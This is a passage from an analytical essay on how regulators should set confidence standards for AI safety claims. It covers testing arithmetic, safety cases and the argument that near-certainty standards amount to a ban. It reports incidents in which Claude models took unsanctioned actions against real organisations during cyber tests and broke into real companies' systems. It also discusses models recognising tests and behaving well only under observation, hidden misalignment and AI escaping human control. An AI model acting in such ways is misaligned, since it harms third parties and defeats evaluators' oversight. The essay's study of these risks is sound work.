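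US nuclear regulators have used the mean in this way. Travers (1999), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, explains that their safety goals account for uncertainty implicitly because they apply to the mean. But a mean reflects only the uncertainties included in the calculation, and the staff still wanted the policy to say that decision-makers must consider every type of uncertainty, including mistakes in the model and accidents it leaves out.

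### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

In the lognormal example, halving the median also halves the mean and every other percentile, so a better estimate also makes the bad cases less severe. Requiring 95% confidence therefore keeps the mean within the limit, however low the limit is set.

But safety arguments can fail in a way that has nothing to do with the number they produce. Suppose that if the developer's argument is mistaken, the true chance of the accident is 1 in 100 a year, whatever the developer claimed. The regulator wants an overall chance of no more than 1 in 10,000, and lets half of that come from the possibility of a mistaken argument. The chance of a mistake must then be at most

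$$\frac{0.00005}{0.01}=0.5\%.$$

If the harm is 100 times worse and the limit falls to 1 in 1 million, the chance of a mistake must be at most 0.005%. The required confidence rises from 99.5% to 99.995%, but severity is counted only once, in setting the limit. A fixed confidence requirement of 95% would be too low for either limit.

Very wide uncertainty causes the same problem. If the standard deviation is two powers of ten, the mean is about 40,000 times the median, but the 95th percentile is only about 1,950 times the median. A system could therefore pass at 95% confidence with a mean 20 times the limit.

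The objection that severity is counted twice is correct if the regulator already limits the mean and then asks for extra confidence. It is wrong if the regulator limits only the claimed frequency and uses the confidence requirement to limit the mean. The second case seems more common for frontier AI, where an entire argument may rest on a test that missed something.

### Reasons for a further margin

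Some people would want a margin even if the regulator used the mean. They have four main reasons, and most of them don't support a margin that grows with severity.

The evidence usually comes from a developer that wants to proceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that companies can exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the results they want. If developers' estimates tend to be three times too low, a reviewer should multiply them by three, whether the accident would kill 50 people or 5,000. The bias does depend somewhat on severity, because the lower limits set for worse harms are harder to meet and so more tempting to get around. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so beyond a certain size a worse disaster gives it no extra financial reason to be careful. But it's better to tackle the bias directly. Koessler and colleagues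 suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release.

Even an honest developer will tend to underestimate risk if it compares several versions of a system and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose five versions are equally dangerous, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The lowest estimate will typically be about 15 times too low, or about 35 times too low with ten versions. The correction depends on the number of versions and the size of the errors, not on the number of possible deaths.

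Both corrections may need to be larger for catastrophes, because people have less data about them. But in that case, the size of the margin should depend on how much data is lacking. A dam above a city could need only a small margin if engineers understand it well, even though its failure could kill thousands of people.

Irreversible harm is a better reason for a margin that grows. If an AI agent corrupts more files than its developer expected, the developer will probably find out within weeks and can withdraw it. If society could not recover from a catastrophe, nobody could use the lesson. A limit based on deaths leaves out this lost chance to correct a mistake. But the margin should depend on whether society could recover and learn, which is only loosely related to the number of deaths. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, but investigators often find the cause and airlines fix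 the rest of the fleet. If the regulator has already included the lost chance in its measure of harm, it shouldn't count that loss again in the margin.

The remaining reason is a dislike of unknown odds. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second urn. They might also prefer a well-established risk of 1 in 10,000 to a risk whose estimates average 1 in 10,000 but could be wrong by several powers of ten. Defenders of expected value regard this preference as a mistake.

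Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, argues that researchers had confused risk aversion with disaster aversion. Earlier methods of scoring FN curves penalised large accidents but did not account for uncertainty about how often accidents happen. Bedford's method accounts for that uncertainty and has a separate setting for each kind of aversion. A regulator that disliked both large accidents and unknown odds could adjust for each without counting the same thing twice. But a dislike of unknown odds might only justify a constant margin, such as treating every uncertain risk as twice its mean. It would justify a margin that grows with severity only if people disliked unknown odds proportionately more as the stakes rose. Perhaps they do, but a regulator would need to defend that claim separately.

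### Counting severity once

The simplest solution is to account for severity only in the limit. The regulator lowers the limit as the harm grows, at a slope it is prepared to defend, and applies it to the mean. It corrects the estimate for bias in the same way for every severity class, unless the evidence is worse for some.

Alternatively, the regulator could keep the claim fixed and raise only the required confidence. This suits claims that contain no frequency, such as Anthropic's claim that a model falls short of CB-2. When a claim does contain a frequency, the percentages soon become hard to use. In the lognormal example, the regulator would have to raise the required confidence from 95% to 99.987% to get the effect of a hundredfold lower limit, and hardly anyone could tell 99.987% from 99.9% by judgment.

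Where nobody can measure a frequency, the rigour required for each severity class can replace both numbers, as it does for aircraft software.

A regulator can also require more rigour for severe harms alongside a limit without counting severity again, as long as the rigour affects only how carefully people assess the risk. HSE's guidance accepted a qualitative assessment for low risks but expected a full numerical one near the intolerable boundary. A more careful assessment can raise or lower the estimate, whereas a higher confidence level always makes the test harder to pass. The developer still pays for the extra work, so the regulator should check that it is likely to change the estimate.

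### Proposals for AI risk limits

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to state risk limits for different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that they spend their safety budgets consistently. They think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. For now, they would use the limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and would base most decisions on those thresholds.

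They recommend lowering the limit to create a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse. They also note that some regulators are more averse to larger accidents, and cite the Dutch nuclear limit, which follows the same line as the Dutch industrial one. Severity therefore affects only the limit, but it could still be counted there three times, through the ordinary slope, the extra steepness and the margin. A regulator that followed this advice would need to publish how much each contributed.

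Existing limits give little guidance on the right total because they vary so widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That is a factor of 100,000, much larger than the factor of 28 from double counting.

Caputo and colleagues come closest to the practice the objection describes. They want safety buffers between risk tiers so that measurement error doesn't put a system in too low a tier, with larger buffers where the error is larger. Those buffers allow for uncertainty, but they also want larger buffers in higher tiers, and a higher burden of proof for anyone who wants to shrink them, because safeguards may fail and the harm to society is greater. The possibility of safeguards failing could justify a larger buffer if failures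 are harder to predict in the higher tiers. The greater harm is already part of the tier, which they define by expected harm.

The EU's Code of Practice ties its margin to uncertainty. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the margin must allow for improvements to a model after it is assessed, tests that underestimate its abilities, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. None of these depends on how many people an accident would kill. But the paper also reports that developers often leave out the margin, and that most rely on capability thresholds that do not directly state the likelihood or severity of harm. Those developers are more likely to leave severity out than to count it twice.

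## How much confidence present AI safety evidence can support

A developer needs evidence strong enough to justify the confidence a regulator asks for, whether that is 95% or 99.99%. Tests are the natural place to start, because it is easy to calculate how much confidence a given number of them can support.

### The arithmetic of tests without failures

Suppose a system has a probability $p$ of failing any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any $p$ that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest $p$ that remains satisfies

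$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1%, and 3 million support a rate below one in a million. At 99.9% confidence, the bound for $n$ trials is about $6.9/n$. In this ideal setting, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many trials, while lowering the bound by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many.

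A model that handles 100 million requests a day and fails on one in a million still fails 100 times a day. For a catastrophe, the relevant trial might be one model in public use for a year. If companies had run 100 comparable models for a year each without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk would still be about 3% per model per year, and the next model would probably be more capable than those 100.

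It takes far fewer trials to show that a system is unsafe than to show that it is safe. The UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the runs, or 21%. The true rate under those conditions was probably between about 10% and 36%. If the model had taken no such actions in any of the 43 runs, the institute could have concluded only that the rate was below about 7%.

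### Ultra-reliable software

Measuring a failure rate of one in a billion would take impossibly long tests, and two papers from 1993 examined whether other evidence could replace them. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a program that has run for $t$ hours without failing. If the tester knew nothing useful beforehand, there is only about an even chance that the program will run for another $t$ hours without failure. They also considered other evidence, such as a falling rate of bugs and a record of good engineering practice. Combining all this evidence allowed engineers to demonstrate higher reliability, but still far less than they needed. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers had no way to validate ultra-high reliability in complex software and should design systems with that in mind.

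Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined a possible solution, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions would almost never fail together. But showing independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring the reliability directly. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had also found evidence against independence in 1986, when they ran 27 versions of one program on a million tests and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

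Neither paper says that such software is unsafe, only that nobody can demonstrate such high reliability in advance.

### When a model recognises the test

The $3/n$ bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the tester notices every failure. Unlike aircraft software, an AI model may respond to the same input differently in a test than in real use.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Only 30 of 300 clean trials are then informative about how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises every test, even 3 million clean trials put no limit on that rate. The trials also aren't independent, because a single tendency to behave well under observation would explain all the clean results. In practice, the tester doesn't know what share of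 the tests the model recognises and can't find out by running more of the same tests.

Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, and either would produce the same good behavior in the scenario. To tell them apart, researchers would need other evidence, such as results from tests the models can't distinguish from real work or from tests that suppress this awareness.

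Testers can also miss failures. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Claude's instructions had led it to believe that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

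Finding 3 incidents in 481 million runs does not show that such incidents happen less than once in 160 million runs. The first stage of the scan flagged only about 2% of the transcripts for signs of internet access, so most runs probably gave the model no chance to break into anything real. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and could also have missed some incidents.

### How doubt accumulates in an argument

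Tests alone can't establish that a frontier system is safe, so a safety case has to combine them with other claims, each of which might be false. Barrett and colleagues studied this problem using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound. They then estimate the probability that each basic part is true and use those estimates to work out the probability of the main claim.

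Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a small fragment of a cyber safety case. The claim in this fragment is that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within five more, and the developer must shut the model down within another day. Each step adds two parts to the argument, the evidence for the step and an assumption that the evidence is adequate. A seventh part is the assumption that the three steps together are enough.

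They started with illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, along with some doubt about the assumptions. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave an overall confidence of 20%. Then they worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven parts are equally certain, each needs a probability of

$$0.95^{1/7}\approx 0.993.$$

A second method adds up the doubts and gives almost the same answer, about 99.3%, because each of the seven parts can have only a seventh of the permitted 5% doubt. If each part were 95% certain, the overall confidence would be just 70%. A pandemic might justify requiring 99.99% overall confidence, and each part would then have to be about 99.9986% certain. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach even 99.3% for claims about future attacks, and a complete safety case would have many more than seven parts.

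The calculation assumes that every part is necessary and that the parts are independent. Independence is doubtful here, since the same team and budget might support the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown. If the parts tend to be true or false together, the developer needs less certainty in each. If they are always true or false together, 95% confidence in each part gives 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues say that multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts both assume independence, but only multiplication needs it. Subtracting the total of the doubts from 100% gives a lower bound on the overall confidence, however the parts are related.

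The method also penalises thoroughness. A developer that replaces one vague step, rated at 95%, with ten explicit steps rated at 99% each lowers its confidence to about 90%, even though the second argument is easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, but that makes the figures less reproducible. The method is more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether a system has met a 99.99% threshold.

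Parallel arguments can help, because the claim holds if any one of them is right. Suppose a developer has two arguments that its model won't help start a pandemic, one from the model's lack of skill and one from its safeguards, and is 90% sure of each. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if there is also a 2% chance of a shared mistake that would defeat both, such as an unexpected way of using the model that bypasses the filters and makes it more skilful, the chance that both fail rises to about 3%. A third argument with the same weakness could not bring it below 2%. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made related mistakes, so a developer should have to show that its arguments don't share weaknesses.

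### The ceiling set by flawed arguments

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described a general limit on such arguments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than the probability it gives. The total probability is

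$$P(\text{disaster})=P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{sound})+P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{disaster}\mid\text{flawed}).$$

Suppose a safety case concludes that a model has a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total is

$$0.99\times 0.000001+0.01\times 0.001\approx 0.000011,$$

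or 11 times the stated figure. Even if the developer improved its calculation until the first term was zero, the total would still be 1 in 100,000. To go lower, it has to make the argument less likely to be flawed, add a different argument, or limit the damage if both are wrong. With a second, independent argument that has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, the total falls to about 2 in 1 million.

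A one-in-100 chance of a flaw is probably too optimistic for AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second such report, says that Anthropic retroactively revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the eleven-month gap in its filters. The earlier assessment contained a factual mistake that nobody had noticed. A single case can't establish how often such mistakes happen, but this one concerned something much simpler than the motives of a neural network.

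### How real safety claims have fared

Anthropic has published several arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited, but doubted that the company's tests would reveal some kinds of misaligned reasoning. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again disagreed mainly about how sensitive the tests were, since the model might recognise that it was being tested (METR, 2026).

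By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". This claim rests on four weaker ones. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". The training methods Anthropic used, and experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

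These arguments are parallel, and a calculation shows how far they could lower the probability of misalignment. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds, and that each "unlikely" argument alone would lower the probability to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. Together, the four would lower it to about 2% if they are all independent, but only to about 12% if just one of each kind adds anything new. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that hid its aims well could make both the tests and the record of earlier models look reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

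In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the catastrophic risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

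A reviewer can believe that a model is safe and still find that the evidence falls short of the standard of proof. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure that the model is safe before reading the developer's report. Suppose also that the report would certainly be reassuring if the model were safe, but would be reassuring 80% of the time even if it were unsafe. After reading a reassuring report, the reviewer should be about 96% sure. That is enough for a best guess that the model is safe, but the reviewer had nearly all of that confidence beforehand, and the report does almost nothing to help the developer reach 99.9%.

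Limited capability reassured METR, but that argument weakens with each new model because developers are trying to make their models more capable. The evidence about safeguards and alignment has to improve to make up the difference.

METR's reviews of automated AI research follow much the same pattern. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders have trouble checking such judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

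In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing safety claims is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

### Do safety frameworks claim too much?

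The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, has published a harsher criticism, which represents only its authors' views. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much risk would be acceptable after all precautions, or described a process for estimating it.

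Collman and colleagues mainly object to how the policies handle false negatives. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, but the policies treat a model that scores below a threshold as if its abilities were below it. Collman and colleagues rewrite several sentences from the policies, adding the missing qualification in braces, so that safeguards apply to models "{assessed as}" reaching a dangerous level. They want developers to estimate the chance that this assessment is wrong.

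Collman and colleagues also object to leaving out poorly understood risks. Anthropic's policy mentioned the danger of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, because Anthropic considered the capability not yet well enough understood. They reply that a poorly understood risk is not necessarily small. A developer could reasonably set persuasion aside if it had shown that the chance of persuasion causing a catastrophe was below some figure.

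If a company releases a model whenever it has followed the procedures in its policy, it is acting as if everything the policy omits adds up to an acceptable risk, and it ought to be able to explain why. This applies even though the policy is worded as a set of procedures, and leaving a risk out of it does not imply that the risk is zero.

A stronger objection to publishing numerical risk estimates is that they would be of very little use. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves conclude that it may often be impossible to give reliable absolute probabilities for a safety case. A developer that had to publish a figure might choose a convenient one, and the public might trust it too much. Collman and colleagues answer that honest estimates would have wide ranges where understanding is poor, and that publication would let others criticise them. They are probably right that the public would learn more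 from a range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 than from the word "low". Such a range would also show that the developer could not meet a limit of 1 in 1 million.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins and colleagues, gives a different explanation for why AI safety cases are weak. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, but leave out much of what engineers in those industries do. In the cyber template from which Barrett and colleagues took their fragment, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of development, because choices at one stage affect the dangers at another. A developer worried about weapons might change the training data, which is better than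 hoping to catch the problem in a test before release.

Other AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth having. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risks throughout development. But people who write a safety case for their own employer's product tend to look for reasons why it is safe, a concern that Barrett and colleagues share with the critics. Barrett and colleagues would therefore appoint people inside and outside the company to find flaws. In one example they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident.

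Evidence about how a model was developed would give AI safety cases another line of argument, which the model could not weaken by recognising a test. It is unclear how much this would add, because AI developers have nothing for misalignment comparable to the decades of experience that taught aircraft engineers which practices prevent crashes. Anthropic already uses its training methods as evidence, and judged that they made hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

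### Which severity classes the evidence can satisfy

The confidence needed for approval depends mostly on how much worse a mistaken approval would be than a mistaken refusal. The confidence levels below come from the $H/(H+B)$ rule, and the examples are illustrative.

| Harm if the safety claim is false | Confidence required | Can present evidence provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent corrupts files that customers can mostly restore | 75% | Yes, with a few hundred realistic trials |
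| A misused model cripples one company, a loss 99 times the benefit of release | 99% | Sometimes, if the model is weak or its access is tightly restricted |
| A model helps start a pandemic | 99.99% | Only if the model is far too weak to help |

The file-editing agent has little reason to behave differently on copies of customers' files, so trials on copies represent real use fairly well.

High confidence is harder to justify for the middle class. A developer can test its filters against thousands of attacks, but criminals will invent new ones after release, so the tests do not represent real use. A claim about 50 vetted customers whose activity the developer monitors is much more likely to reach 99% confidence than a claim about the public.

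A small model that fails basic laboratory questions even after training on them might well meet the standard of proof for pandemic risk, because it would be dangerous only if the assessment contained several independent mistakes. The evidence for frontier models is weaker. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 only "with some uncertainty", which implies less than 99.99% confidence. Safeguards provide a second argument, but to meet the standard, the filters would have to work and be nearly impossible to bypass. The evidence on catastrophic misalignment is weaker still, since METR's agreement that the risk is low rests mainly on what the models cannot yet do.

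## Whether a near-certainty bar for extinction risks is a ban

Nobody can yet be 99.99% sure that a frontier model won't help start a pandemic, and a system that might cause human extinction would face a higher standard still. This suggests an objection to severity-scaled standards:

1. Extinction would be so great a loss that the required confidence is very close to 1.
2. No present method gives that much confidence in a system capable of causing it.
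3. So no such system may proceed.
4. A standard that nothing can meet is a ban under another name.

The conclusion that a near-certainty bar amounts to a ban is roughly right today for systems above some level of capability. But the argument for it doesn't establish where that level is, how long the ban lasts or who has imposed it.

### How close to certainty

The required confidence depends on how large a loss someone considers extinction to be. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) considered several values for that loss in the case of particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. If the loss is infinite, only a collider with zero risk can meet the standard.

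Judge Richard Posner valued the loss from human extinction at a finite $600 trillion and calculated that RHIC, a collider on Long Island, would do $100 million more harm than good. Johnson raised the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. (Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives, but the gain is still about $950 million with it.) At $5 million a life, which economists derive from the extra pay for dangerous jobs, the loss from extinction is $30 quadrillion. Including everyone who might live in the next 5 billion years raises the loss to nearly $4 septillion.

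Under the error-cost rule, the highest acceptable chance of disaster is about $B/H$, the benefit divided by the harm. By Posner's figures, RHIC's net benefit is $400 million. The limit is then about 1 in 1.5 million using Posner's value for extinction, 1 in 75 million using the $30 quadrillion loss, and 1 in 10 quadrillion if the harm includes future generations.

An AI system that prevented more extinction risk than it created, for instance by helping to stop natural pandemics, would be worth having however bad extinction is. The first step of the argument assumes that the system doesn't reduce extinction risk overall. Almost any developer could claim that its system does, so a regulator should demand evidence for this benefit as strong as the evidence for safety.

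*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Adrian Kent, 2003) compares several possible risk limits. One is based on British nuclear waste rules, which allow at most a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of an event that might kill about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, that limit is about 1 in $10^{15}$ per year.

| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable chance of global catastrophe |
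|---|---|
| Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic bomb test | 3 in 1 million |
| The risk of extinction from an asteroid | About 1 in 1 billion a year |
| Fewer than one expected death | About 1 in 6 billion |
| British nuclear waste rules, scaled up | 1 in $10^{15}$ a year |
| The same rules, counting future generations | 1 in $10^{22}$ a year |

Kent is unpersuaded by the asteroid comparison, because one unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding another that people could avoid.

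### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion in the air's nitrogen. Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million. He supposedly added that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

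There are good reasons to doubt this story. Kent found no probability in the Los Alamos report on the danger, and nothing from which anyone could have calculated one. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, many of Compton's quotes in the interview repeat his 1956 book almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Horgan also gives a different number, one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Kent still thinks Compton probably said something of the kind, because Compton never corrected Buck.

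If he did, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths (three millionths of the 2.3 billion people then alive) to get the bomb in wartime. An AI company with a product to sell could not simply use the same limit.

Bethe based his confidence on calculations rather than a probability. They showed that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, however hot the explosion. Soon after the war, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and he later called it "simply impossible". A well-tested theory can therefore justify near-certainty before anyone runs the experiment, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a powerful model will do.

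### A Compton figure for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a similar figure before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with three students, calls this figure the Compton constant and defines it as the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark estimated it at 90%, according to a newspaper report preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

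The probability that an AI escapes human control differs from the probability that it causes extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that a loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. If the chance of escape were 1 in 100, and 1 in 100 escapes led to extinction, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 10,000, but nobody has good evidence for either of the first two figures.

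A limit on the risk from each system also has to account for the number of systems. At Compton's limit of three in a million, 1,000 independent systems would carry a combined risk of about 0.3%.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European physics laboratory, reviewed the safety of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) without setting a limit. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, argued mainly from cosmic rays, which hit the Earth with more energy than the collider's particles. They estimated that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun without destroying either.

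The comparison has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the collider might be slow enough to stay. The reviewers gave three answers. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the fast ones too. And if they were both stable and neutral, dense stars would have stopped the fast ones, and any dangerous ones would have destroyed those stars, which astronomers can still see. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

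One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke elsewhere of probabilities below 1 in $10^{40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No safety argument can justify such a number, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is far larger. In the 2008 version of *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied this to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths to run the collider, and the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument that it was, and they wanted further analysis before the collider started.

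There was reason to worry about flaws in safety cases. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people on a planet that had survived by luck would observe the same thing. The first version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* had also described a risk bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but the reviewers dropped the phrase after Kent criticised it.

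The LHC went ahead, and Johnson found that no court had ruled on whether it was safe enough, because opponents' lawsuits had failed on jurisdiction. Physicists had a much better safety argument than any AI developer has today, and it still did not clearly meet the limit that Ord and colleagues tried. A regulator that applied such a limit to AI would be stricter than CERN was. That may be right, but the regulator could not cite the LHC as a precedent.

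### Which systems the standard would stop

The second step of the argument applies only to systems that could cause extinction. A weak model, such as a spelling checker, can meet the standard, however strict, with an inability argument and needs no proof of good motives.

The hard cases are systems near the line. Evaluations can't certify that a model is safe, as the UK AI Security Institute has acknowledged, but they may be good at clearing weak models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A failed test is evidence of safety only if the model was trying to pass. When tests can't settle whether a system is safe, whoever carries the burden of proof loses, so the standard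 would also stop some harmless systems.

Even if no present method can meet the standard, a future one might, though the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks none ever will. *Why They Disagree* (2025) presents his argument that controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual motion machine, because complex software that keeps changing itself would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. If he is right, the ban is permanent. But he is arguing against a guarantee of safety, and if extinction is given a finite value, the standard requires only that the risk be very small. One of his own premises is that formal proof can approach certainty without reaching it. Keeping the total risk below 1% for a century would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is very difficult but not obviously impossible.

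The third step depends on what "proceed" covers. If the standard applied only to release, a developer could still train the system and use it internally, which might be just as dangerous. If it applied to training, nobody could study the finished system to gather the missing evidence. Developers would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker models, which might never meet the standard, so a temporary ban could last indefinitely.

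As for the fourth step, an unmet standard has the same effect as a ban until someone finds a way to meet the standard. An unconditional ban, however, would stay in place whatever the new evidence, just as the Delaney Clause kept an additive banned even when excellent evidence showed that its risk was tiny.

### People who want the ban

Some people accept the argument and see nothing wrong with its conclusion. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement, published in *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says the prohibition should stay until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)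 reports that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would also rule out artificial general intelligence, which is less powerful than superintelligence.

A signatory writing in Asia Times called the statement a demand for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The statement does include conditions for lifting its restrictions, but they are unusual. Scientists could all agree that the risk was 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about whether that counted as "safely". It also matters whose consensus counts. Johnson warns that consensus among particle physicists proves little about the safety of a collider on which their careers depend, and the same applies to AI researchers with shares in AI companies.

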